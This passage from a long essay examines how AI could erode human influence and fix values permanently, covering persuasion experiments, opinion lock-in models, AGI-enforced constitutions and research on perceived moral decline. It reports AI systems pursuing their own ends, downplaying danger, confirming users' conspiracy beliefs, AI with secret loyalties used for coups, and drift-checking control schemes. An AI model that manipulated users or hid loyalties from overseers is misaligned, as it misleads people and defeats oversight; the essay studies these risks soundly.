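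After making his objections, Davidson tried to write the most convincing version of the scenario he could, and the result is largely about values. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and those that let their AI systems pursue worthless ends of their own gain an advantage. People who profit from this start to think it is fine, and ask who they are to judge if an AI wants to make paperclips. Caring about what happens twenty years from now goes out of fashion. Most people choose AI that plays down the danger, and treat warnings from others as attacks on their status. Those who object start fewer AI companies and own a shrinking share of the economy, and some who do join in change their beliefs to feel better about it.

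Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected, though he called it only plausible. It combines selection with self-justification, and it doesn't require anyone to be stupid or coerced. The reply about honest advice doesn't defeat it, because in this scenario the advice is available but people no longer want it.

He also doubts that such a situation could last long. It requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but not power-seeking. If people set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, the systems might soon fix the remaining flaws. If they were too misaligned to do that, the danger would look more like an ordinary AI takeover.

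### Societies that push back

*Why do we need social singularity?* disputes the premise that each loss makes the next more likely. It argues that gradual scenarios include only this positive feedback and omit the negative feedback that would slow the losses. People who lose their jobs or influence usually organise, and their opponents organise in turn. The paper attributes the omission to a habit of describing society as interlocking systems, which leaves little room for conflict or collective action.

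It also argues that people react to what they expect before it happens. A sound bank can fail, for example, because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. The paper uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in social life that people bring about because they expect advanced AI. Expectations about gradual disempowerment are spreading. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* explained the idea to a general audience, describing a future in which people become thoughtless "approvers" of what machines have done.

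The economist Dani Rodrik takes a middle position in Social Europe's *The Five Stages of AI Grief*. He thinks companies, employers, professions and governments can all decide how far to use AI. He expects the temptation to use it to be strong because the benefits are immediate, and thinks people will need to set deliberate limits to protect their own abilities. This argument for self-binding accepts much of Kulveit and colleagues' premise about incentives.

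Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond with better tools than they have now, so most of the work could wait. This depends on people keeping the power to respond. According to the erosion argument, they lose that power along the way, so people who notice late would have less of it than people who notice early. Competition between states may also discourage limits on AI. Limiting it in the civil service may benefit citizens, but a government that limits it in the army may worry about threats from its neighbours. Pushback therefore makes a smooth loss of power unlikely, at least in countries where people can organise, but it does not guarantee that people would keep their power in the end.

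### How AI affects people's views now

Experiments in 2023 found that people who wrote with an opinionated AI assistant could take on some of its opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested AI persuasion on a much larger scale, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of about nine minutes with a model that tried to move them towards one side, and rated the statement again. Those who talked with the leading models of early 2025 moved roughly 9 to 12 points further towards the model's side than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

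These are large effects for nine minutes of conversation. For GPT-4o, one of the models, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also reports that AI was more persuasive than expert humans, which supports the premise that AI will outcompete people at producing culture.

The models seem to have mostly changed people's factual beliefs. Telling a model to supply plenty of information raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Telling it to use moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of values the listener already holds, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. False claims can still do lasting damage, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But someone who changes their mind about a housing policy after hearing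 new figures may still hold the same values.

The same experiments give some reason to doubt that one actor would monopolise persuasion. Training with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. A small, freely available model rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one, when a second model trained to predict what would persuade chose its replies. If many groups can do this, they may push people in many directions.

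*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. AI models rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's picture of reality, value judgements or actions. On a test set, more than 95% of these ratings fell within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

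About 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for instance because the AI confirmed that the user was the target of a conspiracy. If a chatbot held 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

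Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none. Some users, for example, had sent messages that the AI wrote for them and later said that it hadn't been them speaking. The lack of cases for value judgements is mildly reassuring, but the method would miss most of the changes in values that matter here. People whose values have changed will judge the change by their new values and may be pleased with it, so they may not come back to express regret as someone might over a message. The researchers treat their rates as probable lower bounds.

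Moderate or severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated, though the kind of people who give ratings may have changed over that time. Users gave conversations with such cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers use ratings like these in training, so a market that follows consumers' immediate preferences could make the problem worse.

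### Whether AI narrows the range of opinion

AI could also affect values by making people more alike. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that language models learn opinions from people, repeat them with added authority, and then learn from people again. They modelled this with a group of people and one AI, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, everyone gets new evidence, and the AI combines everyone's current opinions and announces the result. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion, so they count their own evidence twice. Their inflated confidence then feeds into the AI's next announcement.

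Let there be *N* − 1 people, let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion, and let λ₂ be the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting an opinion as much as one's own. If

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

then the group is certain to miss the truth, however much evidence arrives. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds it. With 100 people, it takes weights only slightly above 0.1 to cross the line.

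Qiu and colleagues point out that trust usually shrinks as groups grow, which makes disaster less easy than this condition suggests. If the AI divided a total weight of 1 equally among its users, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, meaning that people would have to trust the AI more than they trusted themselves. Some users in Sharma's study apparently did, since they told Claude that it knew better than they did, but such users were rare.

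Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people who kept consulting an AI authority on four topics from an online debating forum. On all four topics, opinions started out varied and ended up bunched near one extreme. The simulated people had no friends, jobs or experiences that might have changed their minds, so the simulation mainly illustrates the mechanism.

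Their real-world data came from WildChat, a year-long record of how 167,062 people used ChatGPT models through another website. The researchers extracted the ideas users mentioned that related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the most active users individually and allowed for other influences, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

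This evidence is weak. The researchers call it early-stage and don't know why the drops occurred. The measure also records what people bring up with a chatbot, which can change even if their opinions stay the same. Someone who starts using the chatbot for contracts instead of debates will mention fewer moral ideas without having given up any.

### From nine minutes to several centuries

A single measurement after one month is weak evidence of how long a change in opinion will last. Suppose a conversation shifts opinion by 10 points and 4 points remain a month later. If the effect keeps shrinking by 60% a month, only 0.04 points will be left six months after the conversation. But if the people who still agree have adopted the opinion as their own, all 4 points could last for life.

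Repetition matters more than the size of any one effect. If the person had a similar conversation every month, always pushing the same way, and each effect faded at that rate, the total shift just after each conversation would level off at nearly 17 points for as long as the conversations continued. If the conversations pushed in different directions, most of the shift would cancel out. In the toy model from the first section, AI persuasion could likewise act as random shocks or as a steady push, which is harder to correct. A steady push would be more likely if billions of people used a few models with similar training.

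None of these studies tests the central premise, that institutions neglect people they don't need, because the institutions studied still depend heavily on human work. Sharma and colleagues suggest an intermediate stage in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone. If these teams' work reflected their human members' values less faithfully, the economy could reward the loss of those values long before AI replaced anyone completely.

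Long randomised trials would give better evidence on culture. Qiu and colleagues propose a browser extension that alters what a chatbot tells different users, so that researchers could compare them directly. The cultural part of the argument would be much weaker if, after ten years, heavy users of different AI systems still held as wide a range of values as light users did. It would be stronger if heavy users' values steadily converged on those the models' answers favoured.

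For institutions, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks a single system handles. Override rates are ambiguous on their own, because people should overrule AI less often as it improves. To get round this, an organisation could occasionally insert a recommendation it knows is bad and count how many people catch it.

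If the premise about dependence is right, governments should also become less responsive to what most citizens want in the countries where wages' share of income falls fastest, and weak democracies should change before strong ones. If wages' share of income halved and governments still followed public opinion as closely as before, that would be strong evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Laws on whether AI systems may own property deserve attention too, since one of the co-authors expects AI rights to be the first of the critics' safeguards to fail.

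The claim that the loss is permanent would be weaker if institutions regularly took work back from AI when they disliked the results, and stronger if they tried to and found that nobody remembered how to do the work.

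## The case that AI will let some actors fix values permanently

Even if AI leaves power with a few hundred people, as Davidson expects, their values need not last. Rulers have always died, their heirs have often disagreed with them, officials have disobeyed, and neighbours have invaded. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI could remove most of these obstacles and give somebody outcome control for the first time. Whoever held it could build institutions to pursue chosen values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

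Their argument is mainly about whether actors could fix values permanently, and they say much less about whether anyone would do it. It applies to good and bad values alike. Their examples include democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for one religion, and the wishes of a particular group.

### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues use "value lock-in" to mean that powerful actors have become very unlikely to adopt values outside a much narrower range than before. Lock-in must last at least millions of years, though it need not be permanent, and it must make a large difference to how good the future is.

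In *The Precipice*, Ord defines lock-in by ability, as a state in which key features of a civilization are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this approach because it is often unclear who is able to change what. If rulers create AI systems that dislike a certain change, for example, it is hard to say whether those systems are able to make it. So they base their definition on what a very well-informed observer would expect to happen. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that this definition covers both a tyrant who hastily imposes a first guess and a society that has reflected for centuries and remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind. Supporters of a long reflection hope for something like the second outcome and fear the first.

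### How an AI institution could last

Writing preserves words, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing. With AGI, founders could store a mind that would answer such questions. This mind might be an emulated human brain, or an AI system that had discussed hundreds of difficult cases with the founders.

Keeping the stored mind intact is the easiest part. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, and once a year a computer compares the copies and restores whatever the majority show. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 years. With 15, it is wrong about once in 1.7 trillion years, and 33 copies would protect a trillion digits at least as well as 15 protect one. Engineers have much more efficient methods. All these methods assume that copies fail independently, so the institution would store them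 far apart, where no single earthquake or meteor could destroy them all.

The institution also needs workers who stay loyal. Many regimes have fallen because soldiers or officials stopped supporting them, and AI systems could take over those jobs. This depends on solving the alignment problem, but Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version would be enough. The AI need only be about as capable as a human, with goals close to the founders' goals. It can be slow and expensive to check, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. To limit drift, the institution could often reset its AI systems to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put important decisions to a vote among systems with different histories.

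If the institution already dominated the world, its loyal AI systems could far outnumber everyone else. It could assign one to watch each person, though stopping others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space would probably be enough. Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less sure about loyalty, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could stop changing.

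*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) describes how a country, company or alliance that dominates the world might keep its constitution forever. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It would then put the AGI in charge of the state, or make all military and police AI obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in many places. Because the AI systems doing the daily work would learn as they went, it would regularly reload the original AGI to check that their goals had not changed.

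Suppose the constitution bans torture, but after 300 years of fighting terrorists the working AI systems have come to permit "stress interviews". The original AI system, which has none of their experience, judges these to be torture, and the institution resets the working systems. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. Two countries could protect a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's armed AI was loyal to the treaty.

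Companies already write constitutions for AI, but they can change them. Anthropic published a revised one for Claude in January 2026, and Reason (2026) noted that the industry had begun to use the language of constitutions much more urgently. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, describe a broad effort by the US federal government to dictate the values in AI models, and argue that regulating what these constitutions say raises First Amendment problems. People are already contesting who chooses an AI's values, long before anyone can make that choice permanent.

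### Other ways to make values last

MacAskill also considers what would happen if rulers didn't die. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on how much ageing has mattered. Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Both could be right if succession changes a regime's ideas but most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing. Immortality would then matter mainly to rulers who had already overcome their rivals.

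People who do die could design successors who share their values. A dictator would not need to watch citizens who were designed never to rebel. Such citizens might be free in Carlsmith's sense, since they would act on values they really held, but none would dissent. Dissent could also disappear without a dictator if all parents chose children who agreed with the morals of the day. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work similarly, and that designing people could end it.

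People might even fix their own values. A zealot could choose to become certain of a religion, so that no evidence could count against it, and social pressure might push ordinary people to do the same to prove their loyalty. Someone who chose to want to obey a teacher, and to want to keep that desire, would have no wish to undo the choice.

MacAskill also expects some of the forces that have upset past plans to weaken. New technology would stop disturbing society once people had invented nearly everything they could. A single world power would face no foreign competitors. If no power dominated but defence was much easier than attack, each power could keep what it held. Assadi treats a strong defensive advantage as protection against an evolutionary future, but MacAskill points out that it would also preserve whatever division of power existed when the advantage arose. If defenders can hold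 star systems indefinitely, the groups that claim or buy them first might keep most of the universe's resources, even if nobody had meant to determine the distant future.

### Ten years, then twenty

Nobody would need all of these tools at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for only ten years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage were twice as long as the last, ten stages would cover about 10,000 years, and 17 would cover more than a million.

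The doubling does not guarantee success. If each stage carries a 10% risk of failure, the chance of getting through all 17 is about 17%, and it falls with each further stage. If the leaders instead halve the risk at each stage, starting from 10%, they have about an 81% chance of never failing. They therefore have to become safer much faster than their plans grow longer. AGI might allow this, but no past regime has managed it for long.

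Leaders would have strong motives to try to fix values permanently. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if AI made wars and shifts of power happen much faster, rulers might need far more stable institutions just to live out their natural lives safely. Once they had built those institutions, making them last even longer might take little extra effort. Idealists could also want permanence. MacAskill observes that democrats who could prevent fascism forever might think it reckless not to, as might fascists who could prevent democracy.

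He thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will have effects that last about as long as civilization. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he gives more than a one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress, will start within ten years. He also thinks choices made before the technology exists could matter. If the United States led the way to superintelligence and AI then enforced liberal institutions, the people who wrote the US Constitution might turn out to have shaped the very distant future.

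### The people who would choose

Lewis calls the people who would hold this power Conditioners, and he contrasts them with earlier educators. Those educators also wanted to mould children, but they lacked the means, and Lewis is thankful for the stubbornness of real mothers, nurses and children. They also believed that the morality they taught applied to themselves. Lewis compares them to old birds teaching young ones to fly, and the Conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape the birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

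Lewis argues that the Conditioners will still act even though conscience cannot guide them, because they will still have desires. Explaining away every claim that something is good does not remove desire, which never depended on such a claim. Their impulses will come from heredity, digestion and the weather, so some may be kind, but only by luck. Everyone born later will be ruled by the impulses of these few people. Humanity's final conquest of nature would therefore leave humanity under nature's control.

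The weak step in this argument is the claim that people stop caring about a value once they understand where it came from. A father who learns that hormones strengthened his love for his daughter does not usually love her less. Carlsmith similarly objects that Lewis neglects people who regard their values as part of nature and still care deeply about things. He also notes that Lewis offers almost no advice to anyone who finds that there is no objective moral law.

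Still, there are more ordinary reasons to fear the same result. MacAskill points out that supreme rulers tend to be cruel and hear little pushback. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds that rulers who expected a moral argument to change their minds could arrange never to hear it. These tools also make Lewis's worry about impulse more serious. A tyrant's whim has usually passed or died with the tyrant, but AGI could keep enforcing it even after the tyrant had lost interest.

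### Hanson's replies

Hanson's 2022 *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which made an earlier version of the case, mixes up two processes. One is takeover, in which an immortal power with stable values conquers the world and forbids anything else. The other is convergence, in which competition in a stable environment eventually makes the fittest values the most common, without any conquest.

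Takeover and convergence both count as lock-in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, which does not require anyone to have chosen the result. But only a takeover gives anyone outcome control. If almost nobody would have chosen the result of convergence, it would be an evolutionary future that had become stable. The precautions also conflict, because people who fear a takeover should want to keep power divided, while those who fear convergence may want a central authority that can restrain competition.

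Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. Cities, clubs and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal. People's values also change during their lives. Software doesn't age, but it decays as programmers alter it. In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson explains that each change to a large program tends to tie more of its parts together, until further changes become so difficult that someone has to write a new program from scratch. Legal systems become tangled in the same way, and few get as thorough a repair as Roman law did when the emperor Justinian simplified it. Empires rise and fall, and Hanson suspects that a world government might rot too.

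Regularly resetting an AGI would partly address the problem of rot. Programs rot because people adapt them to new machines and new customers, while an exact copy running on its original machine stays the same. A reset would undo the changes experience had made to the AGI, but not the exceptions, precedents and special agencies the institution had built up around it. An institution could avoid this buildup by preventing change, but it might then be unable to leave Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, or to defend itself against aliens. Hanson expects competition from other civilizations in roughly a billion years in any case.

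His other main objection is that a takeover is unlikely. He thinks the only scenario in MacAskill's book that could bring one about is an AI quickly becoming more capable than all of humanity combined, and he is sceptical of that. AI's rapid progress since 2022 makes such a leap harder to dismiss, though fast progress could still leave several powers with similar capabilities. In his later essay, MacAskill relies less on a single leap, arguing that a small lead could grow into a decisive one and that separate countries could each fix their own values behind strong defences. *Here Are The Pathways*, a research agenda on lock-in, lists ways a small group could use AI to stage a coup, including surveillance and AI systems with secret loyalties, but notes that there is little empirical work on the threat.

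If several immortal powers survived, they might go on competing. A reader of MacAskill's summary asked whether natural selection would then continue among them, leaving the future no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. It seems that it would if any of them could expand at another's expense. Fixed values would then last only as long as the powers that held them kept winning. Strong defences or binding treaties would prevent this, as would AI that competed equally well whatever its goals were.

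### Whether the meaning survives with the text

Suppose the founders store a rule that every person gets one vote, together with an AGI that understands exactly what they meant. Three centuries later, people learn to copy their minds, and one woman makes a million copies of herself. The rule is unchanged, but the founders never considered whether each copy is a person. The institution can load the original AGI and ask, but it has to explain copying first, and the answer may depend on which example it begins with. The AGI might decide that all copies share one vote if the first example is a candidate who copied himself to win an election, but that each copy needs its own vote if the first example is copies who work as slaves.

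Finnveden and colleagues recognise this difficulty. An AI's goals depend on its other concepts, and if learning changes those concepts, it is unclear what happens to the goals. They suggest looking for three signs of drift. The first is that the AI's wishes plainly contradict the founders' recorded values. The second is that a less informed copy of the AI, given a fair summary of the AI's reasoning, is sure that the AI has broken a rule it was never meant to break. The third is that the AI's verdict depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

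To test for this last problem, the institution could brief many copies in different ways and compare their answers. The founders' values would probably settle the question of the million votes if 99 out of 100 copies agreed, but not if the copies split 55 to 45. In that case, whoever made the decision would be making new law.

Letting less informed copies judge the others risks undoing what the others have learned. An error check can detect that a mind has changed, but somebody has to decide which changes count as learning. Carlsmith asks whether the ancient Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they had not made later values more Greek. One traditional answer is that Aristotle would be, once somebody had explained to him why slavery is wrong. But if an institution had stored Aristotle's mind and used it to check for drift, a copy that came to oppose slavery after years of discussion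 would disagree with the original. The institution would reset that copy unless a summary of the discussion persuaded the original too.

An institution can also avoid the question by preventing new circumstances. It could hide troublesome arguments from its AI, stop people from doing philosophy, or halt technological and social change. Exact preservation of meaning is therefore most plausible in a world where little changes. But lock-in doesn't require exact preservation, because a regime that misread its founders in many small ways could still shut out nearly every alternative.

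### Protecting revision without ending it

The same tools could also protect humanity's ability to correct itself. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. Such an institution could prevent coups and still let voters change the system. However, it might need many of the same copies, checks and loyal enforcers as a dictatorship, and anyone who gained control of the list of permitted sources of change could remove them all.

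In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a lock-in paradox, in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that any power strong enough to protect a long reflection, or to limit competition between nations, might itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example of a bad bargain, in which a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction this century but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% worse forever. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95.

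Institutions that fixed only procedures would have to leave open much more than the result of each vote. They would have to let new groups gain the right to take part, because an electorate of propertied men could hold honest elections forever without including anyone else. People would also need access to ideas that might change their values, including arguments against the AI enforcing the rules. That access conflicts with the precaution of hiding troublesome arguments to prevent drift.

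The voters' own values would have to remain open to change too. If each generation could design successors who agreed with it, elections could continue but always give the same result. Preventing this would require some limit on how precisely parents, companies and states may choose the values of the people and AI systems they create.

Finally, later generations would need to be able to amend the procedure and replace or switch off its enforcer. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major international laws and treaties should contain clauses requiring explicit reauthorization. If an enforcer's mandate ended every 50 years unless people renewed it, its supporters would have to make their case again each time. But voters could also abolish a good procedure by mistake. If each generation had a 1% chance of doing so, the procedure would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations.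 Requiring a larger majority for abolition would improve those odds, but it would also help a minority keep a bad procedure in force.

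## Whether societies notice that their values are changing

Voters who had to renew an institution every 50 years would need some idea of how their values had changed since the last renewal. People can miss a change, and then nobody tries to correct it. They can also see a change that never happened and "correct" values that were fine, which may do more harm than leaving them alone. Psychologists have found some evidence of both mistakes.

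### The decline that people always see

Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 poll questions that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether other people's morals had changed. On 84% of them, most people said that morals had got worse. Polls in 59 other countries gave much the same result. The researchers also asked Americans to rate, on a seven-point scale, how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times. In one study, the average rating was 5.20 for the year participants were born, 4.89 for the year they turned 20 and 4.28 for 2020.

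If morals had really declined like this, people's reports of how others behave should have got worse too. Mastroianni and Gilbert collected another 107 questions that pollsters had asked at least twice, ten or more years apart, with about 4.5 million respondents in total. Some asked whether people had been treated with respect the day before, or had been mugged in the past year. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers, so the researchers concluded that the decline is an illusion. They suggest that people pay more attention to bad news about strangers than to good news, but that bad memories fade faster, which makes the past look better than the present.

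If this explanation is right, people should see no decline before they were born, because they have no memories of that time. Participants did place the start of the decline around their own birth, whenever that was. Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) describes a preregistered replication with 533 people that found the same pattern.

It is therefore well established that people perceive decline. The claim that no decline has happened is much less secure, because a figure as low as 0.3% does not rule out a sizeable change. People's answers differ so much from one another that even a large trend explains little of the variation. Suppose the share of people who trust others falls steadily from 45% to 30%. The variance of the share over time is 0.15²/12, or about 0.0019, while the variance of individual yes-or-no answers is about 0.234. The year therefore explains only 0.8% of the variation,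 even though the share has fallen by a third. In Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, Scott Alexander points out that one of the 107 questions shows a fall of about this size over some 50 years, and that Mastroianni and Gilbert counted it as negligible. By the same arithmetic, the share of people answering yes to a question could shift by nine points near 50%, and the year would still explain less than 0.3% of the variation.

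Alexander also notes that most of the questions cover only the years from about 2000 to 2015. The only one that goes back to the 1960s is whether people are afraid to walk alone near home at night. The share who said yes has risen only from 34% to 37%, although recorded violent crime is now about two and a half times as high. Many people may have moved to safer suburbs, which would explain why their answers barely changed as crime rose nationally.

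Even the claim that Americans have always reported decline at the same rate is open to doubt. Just the Social Facts' *Bad to worse?* (2026) objects that the 177 polls mix more than 70 different questions, which could hide a trend in any of them. When pollsters repeatedly asked, in the same words, how satisfied people were with the country's direction in morals and ethics, the answers became clearly more negative over time. Answers to another repeated question, about whether moral values are getting better or worse, show no clear trend.

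A bigger difficulty in applying this research to moral drift is that Mastroianni and Gilbert mostly measured whether people live up to standards that nearly everyone shares, such as kindness and honesty. When they chose polls about moral change, they left out topics whose moral relevance had changed considerably, such as men holding doors for women. This makes sense in a study of everyday decency, but it leaves out much of what counts as drift.

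Alexander offers another explanation for the perceived decline, arguing that people notice moral drift quite well but mistake it for decay. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that good people go to church, stay chaste until marriage and avoid drugs. By 2020, church membership in the United States had fallen from 75% to 50%, and premarital sex and marijuana had become far more common. This person would see a real change and call it decline, because later generations were no longer trying to meet the standards of 1940.

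If people measure every period against the morals of their birth year, periods before their birth should look worse too. Alexander finds support for this in participants' ratings, which were slightly lower for 40 years before their birth than for 20 years before. But the difference was only about 0.09 of a point in both the original study and the replication, and it wasn't statistically significant in either. The idea also fits questions about "moral values" better than questions about kindness, since few people think kindness has become less popular as an ideal.

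Both explanations give reason to worry about false alarms. In 2015, 76% of Americans agreed that their government should give high priority to "addressing the moral breakdown of the country". Mastroianni and Gilbert warn that leaders who promise to reverse an imaginary decline may gain support they don't deserve. If Alexander is right, morals really are changing, but people who see every change from the morals of their childhood as decay will want to reverse the good changes along with the bad.

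### Guessing how opinions have moved

People do better with narrower questions. Although most Americans saw a general decline, 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved. Mastroianni and Dana (2022), in *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*, compared people's beliefs about how public opinion had changed with polls on 51 issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control. In the study, 943 Americans each guessed how the public had answered 20 of the poll questions in the earliest and latest polls (Mastroianni, *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, Experimental History). The average guess was wrong about the amount of change on 98% of the questions. People overestimated the change on 57%, usually because they thought the past was more conservative than it was, and got the direction wrong on 20%. For instance, they thought support for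 banning handguns had risen since 1987, although it had fallen. Older people, who had lived through more of the change, did no better than younger ones.

Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, reanalysed these data together with two similar studies and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Across issues, the correlation between the average guess and the real change was just over 0.7 in all three studies. Among people who guessed that opinion on an issue had changed, 70% got the direction right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

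Both papers can be right, because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. If opinions on three issues moved by 5, 10 and 20 points and people guess 10, 20 and 40, the correlation is perfect even though every guess is double the true change. People can notice a change if they know its direction, but a society that wants to correct itself also needs to know the size of the change to judge how strongly to respond.

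To explain the largest errors about which way opinion has moved, Vartanova and colleagues suggest that when people have few direct signs of what others think, they infer what others *ought* to think after mass shootings or hot summers. People may also infer public opinion from official decisions. Mastroianni describes a study by Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, who questioned Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in 2015. Respondents' own support didn't change, but they came to think that other people's had risen.

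Such errors could affect laws. Mastroianni and Dana asked people to imagine that support for limiting immigration had risen from 42% to 56%, roughly what participants in the earlier study believed. The respondents thought it much more justifiable for Congress to impose limits then than if support had fallen to 35%, as it actually had.

### Standards that widen as cases become rare

People may also fail to notice an improvement because their standards rise with it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer after the first 200, the students began to call purple dots blue. Neither warning participants nor paying them to be consistent prevented this.

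Another of their experiments tested moral judgement. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed scientific studies. After 96 proposals, the researchers showed some participants fewer clearly unethical ones, and these participants began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had earlier allowed.

This could mislead a real board. Suppose that 30 of 100 proposals are clearly unethical and 30 are ambiguous, and the board rejects 40 in total, all of the former and a third of the latter. Years later, only 6 in 100 are clearly unethical and 51 are ambiguous, but the board still rejects 40 because it now turns down two-thirds of the ambiguous ones. Anyone who counted rejections would conclude that researchers were as unethical as before, although clear abuses had fallen by four-fifths. The problem is that the board may not know its standard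 has changed. Levari and colleagues take no side on whether the new standard is better or worse than the old one.

Later work gives the effect mixed support. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two successful replications with colours. But in a March 2026 comment on FORRT's page *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a researcher wrote that a student had tried to replicate the first dot experiment online and failed. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (2024), Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues asked 138 German students which of 240 descriptions of people showed mental illness. As clear cases became rarer, the students' idea of mental illness widened, but the effect was small and the study had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept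 Change*, note that other researchers found the shift in judgements of women's body size but not men's, so it may depend on what people have learned from their culture. It is also unclear whether the change lasts beyond the experiment.

Albrecht and Spektor also mention a possible remedy. Levari found in a 2022 paper that the shift shrinks or disappears if the remaining cases in the rarer category become more extreme. An ethics board that regularly reviewed the worst past abuses might therefore keep a steadier standard than one that saw only current proposals, though nobody seems to have tried this.

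### Losing track of one's own views

To detect drift in their values by introspection, people have to remember what they used to think. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. When each person turned the page of the questionnaire, a glued strip of paper came away and left two of the statements reversed. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them. 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

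Even people with clear opinions missed reversals. The undetected reversals moved people's ratings by an average of 4.4 points, and nearly a third of reversals went unnoticed even when someone had chosen 1 or 9. However, politically active people caught more of the reversals on current issues. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have replicated this "choice blindness" in a variety of domains.

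An experiment that lasts a few minutes can't show how people lose track of their values over decades, but it makes it more plausible that someone's values could change over 20 years while they sincerely defended each new view as the one they had always held. It also shows a danger in relying on written records. The participants trusted a record of their answers, with their own marks on it, over their memories when somebody had altered it. A society that relies on archives to track its values would need copies held by people who don't trust each other.

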